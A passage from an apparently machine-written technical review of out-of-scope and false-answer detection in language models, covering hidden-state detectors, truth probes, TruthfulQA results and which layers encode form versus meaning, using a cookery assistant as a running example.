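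The test closest to the cookery assistant used models fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. Zhang and colleagues asked them questions from their own field and general questions from elsewhere, then compared the ratios for questions and answers. These are the AUROCs for 7B models when the off-topic questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of general-knowledge reading questions:

| Model's field | Question | Answer | Answer given the question |
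|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Law | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Medicine | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.576 |

The best score depends on the field, and an operator wouldn't know which score to use without off-topic examples to test on. Zhang and colleagues recommend the score based on the answer alone as the most consistent choice. Its results ranged from 0.496 to 0.992 across all their tests.

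They attribute the poor results for questions to how short and uninformative questions are. That would explain scores near 0.5, but not 0.214, which means that the ratio for the mathematics model rated general questions as more normal than mathematical ones. A lack of distinctive vocabulary can't explain this result either, because mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions use plainly different words.

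### Transitions between features in Gemma 2

Shaheen and Mendelson tested their detector, which learns from in-scope texts alone how sparse-autoencoder features follow one another from layer to layer, in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They compared it with the likelihood ratio in the same two models:

| Test | Transitions, 2B | Ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
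| Newsgroups against film-review sentences (far) | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroups against full film reviews (far) | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| One news category against the others (near) | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.79 |
| SNIPS (near) | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| ROSTD (near) | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| CLINC150 (near) | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

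Two other far-OOD tests, on sentence pairs, gave transition scores between 0.970 and 0.988. The weakest far-OOD result was for full film reviews, the texts most like newsgroup posts in length and layout. In the 2B model, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the reviews would also have rejected 62 percent of the normal posts. Some of the success on the other far-OOD tests therefore probably came from differences in form.

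The news results are the method's best case. All the texts are news stories, so they have much the same form, and the transitions beat the ratio in every run. The larger model did worse here, as it did on SNIPS and ROSTD.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested how much the order of the features adds. They listed every feature that was active at each layer for in-scope texts, then scored new texts by how many of their features were on the list. This gave an average AUROC of 0.845. Listing pairs of features from neighbouring layers instead raised it to 0.916, and listing triples gave 0.913. Most of the signal therefore came from which features were active. A list of active features works rather like a list of words, except that one feature can cover several words for the same thing.

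The features themselves seem to matter. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to the model's raw hidden states, marking the 32 strongest coordinates as on and the rest as off, the average on the news tests fell from 0.912 to 0.753. But this is a crude way to treat a hidden state because it discards nearly all the values, so the drop doesn't show that Mahalanobis distance on the same hidden states would have failed.

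On CLINC150, the small model's score dropped to 0.739. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the features are too coarse to represent 150 specific intents, so different requests activate overlapping features and get similar signatures. The ratio scored 0.866 in the same 2B model, which suggests that some of the missing information was available, although the ratio had the advantage of fine-tuning.

The assistant's broad scope may be another reason, because a reference set covering ten domains contains something similar to almost any request. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, studied breadth with a 22-million-parameter encoder, a model that turns each request into one vector. Their detector divides the known requests for each intent into two clusters, draws a boundary around each cluster, and rejects any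 request outside all of them. It did better than seven older methods, but every method's score fell as the share of known intents grew.

Part of that fall may come from the measure, F1, which combines the share of out-of-scope requests caught with the share of rejections that were correct. A detector that always catches 90 percent of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 10 percent of normal ones has an F1 of 0.93 when three quarters of the test requests are out of scope, but 0.82 when one quarter are.

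Shaheen and Mendelson also looked at the detector's worst mistakes on news. When business stories counted as normal, the technology stories it accepted most readily were about money, such as Intel's higher profit and a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. When technology stories counted as normal, it accepted business stories about a Microsoft messaging server and a phone company's data network. They conclude that the detector follows meaning "rather than superficial cues".

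The mistakes are reasonable, but they aren't decisive evidence, because a detector that counted words like "profit", "sales" and "software" would probably have accepted the same stories. The feature labels aren't decisive either, since those for the messaging server included "electron interactions and superconductivity".

### Questions that a knowledge base can't answer

Some assistants look up documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. They have to decide whether their knowledge base, the collection of documents they search, covers a question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make this decision with little compute across 16 domains, including COVID-19 vaccination and substance use. The detectors use vectors from a separate sentence encoder rather than the hidden states of the model that writes the answer.

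They first reduced each vector to a small number of directions along which the documents vary. One way of choosing the directions was to keep those with the most variation, and another was to keep those that best separated in-domain from out-of-domain training questions. They then compared two kinds of detector:

- The geometric rules draw a ball, cube or box around a new question and take a majority vote among the labelled training questions inside. If the shape is empty, they reject the question.
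- The light classifiers, such as logistic regression and a support vector machine, learn a boundary between the two groups.

Both kinds use labelled out-of-domain questions, which the cookery company may not have. In the main tests, these came from the other domains, in equal numbers to the normal ones. The table gives accuracy, the share of questions sorted correctly, with directions chosen for separation:

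| Questions | Ball rule | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Substance use | 0.944 | 0.976 |
| StackExchange | 0.913 | 0.963 |
| MS MARCO web searches | 0.876 | 0.935 |
| COVID-19 with machine-written attacks | 0.937 | 0.893 |
| COVID-19 with 4chan messages | 0.761 | 0.607 |

The ball rule needed 13 directions on average, and the support vector machine needed 136. The first four rows are easy to explain by vocabulary, because questions about vaccines share few specialist words with those from other domains.

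The last row comes from a real attack in which 4chan users sent noisy and hostile messages to a vaccine chatbot. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues labelled 201 of these messages by hand, because some could be answered from the knowledge base. The classifiers had been trained on machine-written attacks, which turned out to be poor training data for detecting attacks written by people.

The geometric rules probably look more robust only because they reject so many messages. Two of them, which use the directions with the most variation, scored exactly 0.766, and so did an unrelated baseline. That would happen if all three rejected every message and 76.6 percent of the messages were out of domain. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also report that most test questions fell outside the learned region.

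A further test used 150 reworded vaccine questions and 150 messages from 4chan. One light classifier, a Gaussian mixture model, accepted 134 of the vaccine questions but rejected only 48 of the messages. GPT-4o, given the same task, accepted 126 and rejected 89. GPT-4o took about three seconds per question, while the light classifiers averaged 26 microseconds.

Letting an out-of-domain question through mainly made the answer less relevant. Human raters scored answers to out-of-domain questions lower for relevance than answers to normal ones, 4.37 against 4.71 out of 5 for COVID-19 and 2.31 against 3.03 for substance use. Correctness scores didn't differ significantly.

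### Same words, different request

An experimenter can find out whether a detector relies on vocabulary by varying the words and the request separately. For the cookery assistant, the test would need four kinds of question:

| | Cookery words | No cookery words |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | How do I simmer chicken stock? | Mine came out flat and burnt underneath. What went wrong? |
| **Out of scope** | Can I deduct a new oven and baking tins from my tax? | Can I deduct my home office from my income tax? |

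Most tests of topic compare the top left cell with the bottom right, but the other two cells are more informative. A detector that relies on vocabulary would flag the burnt cake question and accept the tax-deductible oven question, so its AUROC would fall below 0.5. A detector that relies on what is being asked would score well above 0.5. The questions would also have to match in length. A simpler check is to fit a word-count detector to the same reference set and measure how much the model's hidden states improve its score.

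Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tried part of this control on the pairs of banking intents that RoBERTa confused most, hiding the five words that each pair shared most often. For questions about when a bill is due and how much it is, these included "bill", "pay" and "due". Most of the confusion remained, so shared keywords weren't the only cause. RoBERTa still assigned one due-date question, reduced to little more than "what day" and "my water", to the bill-amount intent with a confidence of 0.84. This doesn't show that RoBERTa was relying on meaning, because "water" may itself have pointed to bills, and classifiers can be very confident about damaged text.

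Another approach is to write out-of-scope requests that are hard to tell from in-scope ones. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2024) found that classifiers missed such requests more often than ordinary out-of-scope ones. Adding the hard requests to the training data improved detection of both kinds.

The sharpest test is in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which builds sets of three sentences from CLINC150 and two similar datasets. One set might contain "I want to order a pizza", its negation "I don't want to order pizza", which uses nearly the same words, and "I am really hungry", which hints at the original request in different words. An encoder passes if it places the original closer to the hint than to the negation.

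Four sentence encoders passed in only 2 to 4 percent of cases. When another direct request with the same intent replaced the hint, they passed in 19 to 24 percent, still far below the 50 percent expected from random distances. Human judges thought that 7 of 59 hints didn't convey the intent and that 9 of 59 negations still did, but these flaws are too few to explain such low scores. In these encoders, shared words brought sentences much closer together than a shared purpose did.

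A distance-based detector that used these vectors would have the same problem. However, the test doesn't cover the hidden states of a small chat model, and it is stricter than a topic filter requires. "I don't want to order pizza" is still about ordering food, so a filter that accepts it has identified the topic correctly, even though it has misidentified the request.

### How much of meaning is topic?

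A detector that catches a change of subject responds to part of a text's meaning, even if it relies on vocabulary to do so. That may be enough for the cookery company, because people seldom use baking terms to ask about tax. A detector that recognised cookery words would reject most tax questions, and its mistakes would mainly affect users who describe a kitchen problem in unusual terms.

The same success is much weaker evidence that a detector can recognise what a text claims or asks for. Individual words often reveal the topic, but a request depends on how the words fit together, and detectors score lower on tests that depend on this difference. The false reply that roast chicken is safe at 47 °C is still about cooking, so a detector that relies on topic has no basis for flagging it.

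## Can they notice a fluent but misleading answer?

Detectors that look for unfamiliar text usually miss fluent but misleading answers, and some of them rank popular misconceptions as more normal than the truth. Classifiers trained on labelled true and false answers do much better, but they owe some of their success to differences in how people write the two kinds of answer, and they do worse when the wording is unusual.

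### Questions that invite a common mistake

Much of the evidence comes from a single benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance, and have a median length of nine words. One asks "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?", and OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that coughing can help. Each question comes with true and false reference answers. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true, so "seven years of bad luck" is a false answer to a question about smashing a mirror.

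The true and false answers often share most of their words and the same sentence structure. "Coughing can stop a heart attack" and "Coughing cannot stop a heart attack" are both grammatical and have the same topic, so a detector can't use grammar or topic to tell them apart.

To build TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model in their study was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94 percent. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, but *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that recent models seem to improve with size, even before any training to follow instructions.

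### A popular falsehood is familiar text

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that it has not learned enough from its training text. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is actually 152,643. The second is that the false statement is likely under the distribution of the training text, which makes it an imitative falsehood. Learning that text better can make a model more likely to repeat it.

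Novelty detection has the same problem with imitative falsehoods. Many cooks falsely believe that searing a steak seals in its juices, and many recipes repeat the claim. Suppose a model gives the tokens of the false answer a geometric mean probability of 1/4 and those of a true but less common answer 1/8. Their perplexities are 4 and 8, so a perplexity detector rates the true answer as more anomalous.

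The false answer about roast chicken at 47 °C is different because few people have written that figure. If the model has learned the correct figure, it may assign the wrong one a slightly lower probability. It may do the same for implausible combinations of words, such as boiling an egg in the freezer.

The multiple-choice version of the benchmark is close to a direct test of perplexity. Lin and colleagues computed the probability each model gave to each reference answer after the question, then calculated the share of the total that went to the true answers. Most models scored below chance, and none scored significantly above it. Answer length may have lowered the scores, because true answers in this benchmark tend to be longer and longer answers get lower probabilities.

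Two further tests suggest that the odd style of some questions wasn't the main cause of the models' false answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models answered more truthfully than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little.

### Scoring the question or the answer

A detector that processes only the question can't distinguish a true answer from a false one. If the test includes each question once with a true answer and once with a false one, both groups have the same scores, so the AUROC is 0.5.

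Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, encountered this limit with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, above the size cutoff for small models. "Hallucination" is the usual term for fluent output that the facts don't support. Some hallucination detectors generate several answers to a question and measure how much they disagree. Aiersilan's test supplied the answers to be judged, but these detectors generated their own instead of using them. They scored between 0.425 and 0.541 on four datasets. Aiersilan attributes these scores to the test, because the detectors measure a model's uncertainty about the question, while the labels describe the supplied answer.

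A score for the question alone can still be a useful warning that the model is likely to answer incorrectly. Testing this requires labelling each question by whether the model's own answer was false. Separating TruthfulQA questions from recipe questions is not enough, because the two sets differ in topic and style, and the comparison doesn't check whether any answer is false. Lin and colleagues' trivia versions would make a better comparison, since they keep the form of each question but remove the misconception.

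### Distances between questions and answers

Even a detector that processes the answer may have little information about whether it is true. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, studied sentence encoders, whose training places texts close together when they occur in similar contexts, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both city names that fit a question about the capital of Australia, so their vectors should be close together. Marín therefore predicted that distances and angles between vectors would not separate true answers from errors with the same vocabulary and sentence frame.

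TruthfulQA provided the test. An AUROC above 0.5 means that a method tends to rate false answers as worse than true ones:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between question and answer | 0.365 |
| Entailment model | 0.311 |
| Marín's geometric score | 0.535 |
| Logistic regression on the answer vectors | 0.731 |

The first two methods rank the answers in the wrong order. False answers tend to be closer to the question than true ones. The entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, also scores them higher. Marín attributes this to misconceptions being stated confidently while true answers are hedged.

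Reversing these scores would raise them to 0.635 and 0.689, but the reversal would not be reliable for other errors. HaluEval-QA pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT was asked to write. Marín found that the correct answer was closer to the question in 88 to 97 percent of these pairs, depending on the encoder.

Marín's own score uses the direction from the question's vector, q, to the answer's vector, r:

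Γ = μ · (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

Here μ is the average direction for truthful answers, scaled to length 1. A low Γ suggests that the answer is false. When Marín computed μ from all the truthful answers, including those being tested, the AUROC was 0.579. Excluding the test answers from μ lowered the AUROC to 0.535, so part of the small apparent signal came from the overlap. The confidence interval for the lower figure included 0.5, which is chance level.

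Errors that change the vocabulary are easier to detect. Marín collected 212 wrong answers from one person who had to answer from memory, and matched them with correct answers whose lengths were within 20 percent. For example, the person described CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, as a way to correct protein folding, which brought in words from another part of biology. On declarative topics like this one, the encoder put the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one in 87.8 percent of pairs. On topics such as programming, where wrong answers kept the usual technical phrasing, the figure was 56.9 percent. This comparison requires the correct answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

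### Six features and no language model

Marín attributes the logistic regression's score of 0.731 to writing style rather than to information about truth in the vectors, because true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged than false ones.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how far style alone can go. They used six features of the answer:

- the number of negations
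- whether the answer starts with a negation
- the share of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the share of words that are distinct.

A logistic regression on these features, with no language model and no access to the question, reached an AUROC of 0.715 on 790 pairs of answers. The encoder's vectors reached 0.731, so they may have added little beyond style. Removing the two negation features lowered the regression's score to 0.592.

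Negation is common in the dataset's true answers partly because the true answer to a question that invites a misconception often starts with "No". But a detector that relied on negation would also reward an assistant for wrongly denying that 74 °C is hot enough for chicken.

The benchmark's makers had already tried to remove such shortcuts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent accuracy on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The makers responded with a version that pairs one true and one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. Namjoo and colleagues tested this newer version, so the 0.715 reflects cues that remained after the redesign. After they removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, the remaining 476 pairs had an AUROC of 0.528 on the same six features.

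### What a supporting passage adds

A misleading answer is easier to detect when the system supplies a passage containing the correct one. The detector can then compare the answer with the passage and depend less on what the model has learned about the subject.

Aiersilan tested a signal that may make use of this, called attention entropy. When a model processes the last token of an answer, attention gives each available token a weight aᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy is

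H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

If four tokens have equal weights, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17. High entropy means that attention is spread widely, which Aiersilan treats as a sign of a false answer. The AUROCs for the three chat models were:

| Dataset | Passage supplied | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Yes | 0.866–0.941 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.489–0.603 |
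| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | No | 0.580–0.686 |

The HaluEval-QA scores come from the first layer. For the other two datasets, the table gives the best of three layers, chosen after seeing the results, and even these scores are low.

Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. First-layer attention works with token vectors that don't yet contain any context, so it can match similar words but can hardly check a claim. Suppose a food-safety passage gives 74 °C for chicken and 63 °C for beef steak. An answer of 47 °C for chicken matches no number in the passage, but an answer of 63 °C matches the steak temperature and might pass as supported.

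The HaluEval-QA result may not depend on the passage. Namjoo and colleagues found that false answers in this dataset average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Their six features, which use neither the question nor the passage, scored 0.973, higher than attention entropy on any of the three models. Aiersilan did not control for length. Length can also distort the results of detectors that score inputs. TurnTrout advises against using HaluEval at all.

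Marín's score for answers with a passage divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and passage, so a value above 1 means the answer is closer to the passage than to the question. Correct answers on HaluEval-QA averaged 1.18 and false ones 0.91, and the average AUROC over five encoders was 0.805. This score may also benefit from the difference in length. It can't detect a false answer that repeats a misconception from the passage, since that answer will be close to the passage.

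### Using the model's own uncertainty

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* makes the best case for using OOD methods to detect false answers. It treats each step of writing as a classification, with each possible next token as a class. A model may be less certain while writing a false answer, even if the finished answer looks normal.

Each token v in the vocabulary has a weight vector w_v, and the model's last hidden state z gives it a logit of w_v · z. Let t be the token with the highest logit. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two scores at each step are

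NCI = (w_t · z) / ‖z‖

fDBD = average over other tokens c of [ (w_t − w_c) · z / ‖w_t − w_c‖ ] / ‖z‖

NCI measures how strongly the hidden state points towards the top token's weight vector. fDBD measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token overtook the top one. Low values indicate uncertainty, so the anomaly score is the negative of either measure, averaged over the answer.

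For example, suppose the top token has the weight vector (1, 0) and its only competitor has (0, 1). At z = (3, 1), NCI is 0.95 and fDBD is 0.45. At z = (3, 2.5), the same token still ranks first, but NCI falls to 0.77 and fDBD to 0.09 because the competitor's score is now much closer.

In the study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model judged them against the reference answers. NCI scored 0.682 and fDBD 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Neither NCI nor fDBD needs labels, a reference set or a second answer from Llama.

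These results are compatible with the below-chance results for the reference answers because the tests are different. Lin and colleagues compared human-written true and false answers to the same question. Here the model generates one answer per question, and the detector can do well by identifying the questions on which the model's predictions are uncertain. It would still miss a misconception to which the model assigns high probability. With an AUROC of 0.68, it would also rank a true answer as more anomalous than a false one about a third of the time.

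Scores were lower for very small models on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. NCI and fDBD scored 0.578 and 0.589 with a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, and 0.619 and 0.639 with the 4-billion-parameter version. The study also found that the advantage over other methods can shrink when an answer is only a few tokens long, as a cooking temperature often is.

### Probes trained on true and false answers

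If labels are available, an operator can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. Aiersilan trained linear probes on the last token of each supplied answer. The probes scored 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. The best layers for TruthfulQA were between the 13th and 19th, in models with 28 or 32 layers.

These scores are far higher than those of any unlabelled detector on TruthfulQA or FEVER. The TruthfulQA scores are also well above the 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues got from six surface features, so those features alone can't explain them. But Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so each probe could have learned other regularities in how people wrote the answers.

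Another test used simple facts and false versions that differed only in the key word, such as naming Berlin instead of Paris as the capital of France. The probes scored at least 0.998. Style can't easily explain this result, but repeated facts might. The test had 200 true statements but only 78 underlying facts, so many of the facts in the test data had probably also appeared in training.

Namjoo and colleagues checked what happens when the style cues change. They trained logistic regressions on vectors from several models, using all 790 TruthfulQA pairs or only the 476 cleaned ones. One set of 131 new pairs reversed the usual cues, with long, hedged false answers and blunt true ones. For another set of 131, the researchers told a language model to write the answers naturally, without shaping them for or against such cues. The classifier had to pick the true answer from each pair, so chance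 is 0.5. The table gives the accuracy for small models and for the six features alone:

| Source of the vectors | Reversed cues, trained on all pairs | Reversed cues, trained on cleaned pairs | Natural style, trained on cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.473 | 0.519 | 0.603 |
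| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Six surface features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.679 |

With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on all pairs chose the false answer almost three times out of four, so it must have relied heavily on style. Cleaning the training data improved the results for most models, but Llama-3.2-3B stayed below chance.

The models' scores of about 0.6 on the natural pairs are weak evidence that the classifiers had learned to recognise truth. The six features in the last row did at least as well as every model, which suggests that these pairs also contain style cues.

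Trained detectors can fail on data unlike their training data, so a cookery company would need to label true and false answers from its own assistant and test the probe on facts left out of training.

### Truth probes and unfamiliar wording

A probe can fail on new text because it learned the wrong rule, or because the hidden states no longer separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second cause by training a new probe for each altered version of a dataset. The alterations were typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French or Spanish. The researchers used perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar each version was to the model.

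Llama 3.1 8B, which is above the size limit for small models, separated ordinary true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less familiar. Translation lowered it without a measurable increase in perplexity, so an operator couldn't always use perplexity to tell that a probe had become less reliable. Negation didn't affect the two kinds of probe that used hidden states.

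TruthfulQA showed the same decline. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as a slope, which is more negative when AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. With small neural networks as probes, the slope was −0.75 for Llama 3.2 3B and −0.10 for Gemma-3 4B. With linear probes, Gemma's slope was zero. That may mean its hidden states are robust, but a probe that scored at chance on every version would also have a slope of zero.

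Some of the decline may come from alterations that change a statement's meaning. A typo that deletes the 4 from "74 °C" makes a true statement about chicken false, but its label stays the same. Translation can also introduce errors. However, scores also fell with extra punctuation and changed word order, which usually don't affect meaning.

Haller and colleagues also looked at exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in a standard test. The probes started with higher scores on these questions, but the scores fell about as quickly as on the full set. So even if the model answers a question correctly when it is written without typos, the probe may not work when a user asks the same question with them.

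For the smallest models, the probe performs poorly even on unaltered text. On simple true and false statements in ordinary wording, it scored 0.94 with Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.59 with the 1B version. Haller and colleagues left the 1B model out of their comparison of model sizes because a score so close to chance has little room to fall, which could make the model look robust.

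## Why do early layers register form before meaning?

Early layers respond to form before meaning because much of a text's form is visible in single tokens, while most of its meaning depends on how tokens combine, which the model works out over several layers. A detector can also miss a difference in meaning that the model has already computed, if the difference is small compared with the normal variation in the hidden states. Using a later layer gives the detector access to meaning that early layers haven't yet computed, but it doesn't necessarily make the difference large enough to detect.

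### What the first layers have to work with

A token's starting vector carries no information about the words around it. In "h0w l0ng d0 i b0il an egg", the misspelt words split into unusual tokens, whose vectors are unusual before the first layer runs. In "How long should I boil an egg in the freezer?", every token is ordinary. Only the combination of "boil" and "freezer" is odd, and neither word's starting vector carries information about the other.

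Attention in the first layer can compare the two words, but only using vectors that don't yet contain context. To register the mismatch, the model also has to connect "in the freezer" with the boiling and use what it has learned about freezers and hot water. Each step can only use what earlier layers have produced, so the response to the mismatch is likely to come later than a response to a strange token.

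*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a similar order in next-token prediction. In early layers, the top-ranked predictions were mostly common tokens, which the paper interprets as statistical guesses made without enough context. Later layers revised most of these guesses. Models could predict function words such as "the" in early layers but used later layers to predict content words and recall facts.

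Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information about spelling and word frequency can survive to the last layer. A later hidden state may therefore contain more information about meaning than an earlier one and still vary mostly with form.

### Grammar at layer 3, meaning at layer 9

Li and colleagues tested this order directly in *How is BERT surprised?*. They fitted a Gaussian for each of the 12 layers in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus. Using more sentences hardly improved the results.

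In the lower layers, the scores largely followed word frequency, because common tokens lay near the centre of the Gaussian and rare ones at its edge. Li and colleagues could not explain why this link weakened in higher layers. In the cookery assistant, a detector that used a low layer might score "Is galangal like ginger?" as more anomalous than "Can I pay my tax late?", because "galangal" is a rare word and the tax question contains only common ones.

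To find out where different anomalies appear, Li and colleagues used pairs of sentences that mostly differed in one word. At each layer, they took the average difference in score between the odd sentence and its normal partner, and divided it by the standard deviation of these differences. RoBERTa gave the clearest results:

| Kind of anomaly | Normal word | Odd word | Where the odd sentences scored higher |
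|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The cats won't *eat* the food | The cats won't *eating* the food | From about layers 3 to 4 |
| Semantics | The plane *landed* on the runway | The plane *laughed* on the runway | From about layer 9 |
| Common sense | Prosecutors accuse *defendants* | Prosecutors accuse *sheriffs* | At no layer |

The division wasn't perfect. Sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane" contain a semantic anomaly, but their scores rose in early layers, much like those of ungrammatical sentences. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical anomalies had a clear effect at any layer. On one small set of commonsense pairs, RoBERTa's Gaussian scored the odd sentence higher 75 percent of the time.

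RoBERTa had some of the commonsense information that the Gaussian missed. Li and colleagues hid the critical word in sentences like the one about prosecutors and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave the two candidates. RoBERTa gave the normal word the higher probability in 93.9 percent of pairs, while the Gaussian identified the odd sentence in 48.5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

However, the two methods had different tasks. The probability was for a single hidden word, while the Gaussian added up scores for every token in a complete sentence. RoBERTa could predict that "defendants" was more likely without its hidden state for "sheriffs" being unusual. The probabilities also failed on another set of pairs in which both the possible and the impossible verb were unexpected, such as a hamster exploring or lifting a backpack. This suggests that the probabilities depended on how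 typical a word was, which doesn't always match whether the event is possible.

### Baking sunlight

These three models process a whole sentence at once, whereas a chat model processes each token using only the ones before it. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) studies Phi-2, a 32-layer model with 2.7 billion parameters that processes text the way a chat model does. The title refers to the N400, an electrical response in the human brain about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its context.

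One experiment used 1,520 sentences with the same template, half of them ending in a word that made no sense. One pair was "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". A logistic regression trained at each layer to separate the two groups did better than chance only from layer 18 to layer 30, with a peak AUROC of 0.723 at layer 22.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's classifier may have missed the signal in the first layers, where they conclude it is absent. The classifier received only one number per sentence and layer, the average of all the coordinates of all the token vectors. If a violation raises one coordinate by 1 and lowers another by 1, that average stays the same. They also tried the median, the variance and two other statistics, but these didn't help, and none of them records which coordinates changed.

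Another of their measurements, the participation ratio, suggests that the normal sentences and those with violations did differ in the early layers, in a way the average didn't reveal. The ratio estimates how many directions a set of vectors varies in. It is 3 if the vectors vary equally in three directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. In layers 1 to 6, the sentences with violations had a higher ratio than the normal ones, by up to 1.9 at layer 5. The cause may simply have been vocabulary. Words like "sunlight" and "gravity" have different starting vectors from "bread" and "murals", so the groups could differ before the model had combined any words.

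The study also covered only one model and one template, and the violation was always the last word. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou call for tests with other models and violations in other positions.

### The same order in larger models

A classifier that receives the whole hidden state is a fairer test of what a layer contains. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained such classifiers at every layer of six models. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is above the limit for small models. To test form, they used grammatical and ungrammatical sentences such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". To test meaning, they used pairs like "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

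Such a classifier can score well by memorising sentences, so He and colleagues also trained it on random vectors, giving each sentence its own fixed vector. If the classifier scored s on the real hidden states and r on the random vectors, the corrected score was

s × (1 + (0.5 − r) / 0.5)

A score of 0.9 stays at 0.9 if the random vectors score 0.5, but drops to 0.72 if they score 0.6. In all six models, the corrected scores were lower for meaning than for form. The meaning scores also generally took more layers to reach 95 percent of their peak.

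Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a similar order without training a classifier to recognise errors. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase, then checked whether sentences close together in the model had partners that were also close together. On their similarity measure, 1 means the nearest neighbours match and 0 means the two sets are unrelated.

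Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of each sentence's last six tokens end to end and compared the results between sentences. Sentences with the same syntax had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer, while paraphrases had low similarity in early layers and high similarity in middle layers. The main results come from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but the pattern was broadly the same in models with 7 and 12 billion.

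Averaging the token vectors also lowered the similarity between sentences with the same syntax and raised it between paraphrases, because averaging removes much of the information about word order. A detector that averages token vectors may therefore be better at recognising a topic than broken grammar, even at the same layer.

Meaning also develops later than form during training. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Acevedo and colleagues estimated how much of each sentence's vector they could attribute to syntax and how much to meaning. The syntactic part accounted for up to about half of the vector's squared length very early in training, while the semantic part grew gradually. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) tracked another aspect of form, the language of the text. Early in training, every layer clearly encoded the language. As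 training continued, this information concentrated in the lower layers, and deeper layers developed representations of meaning shared between languages. Some middle layers still encoded both language and meaning moderately.

The layer at which surface features give way to abstract ones varies between models. According to the review of earlier work in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), this shift seems to come earlier in recent models such as Llama and OLMo than in BERT and GPT-2. Layer 9 of RoBERTa is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use in another model.

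### Obvious differences before subtle ones

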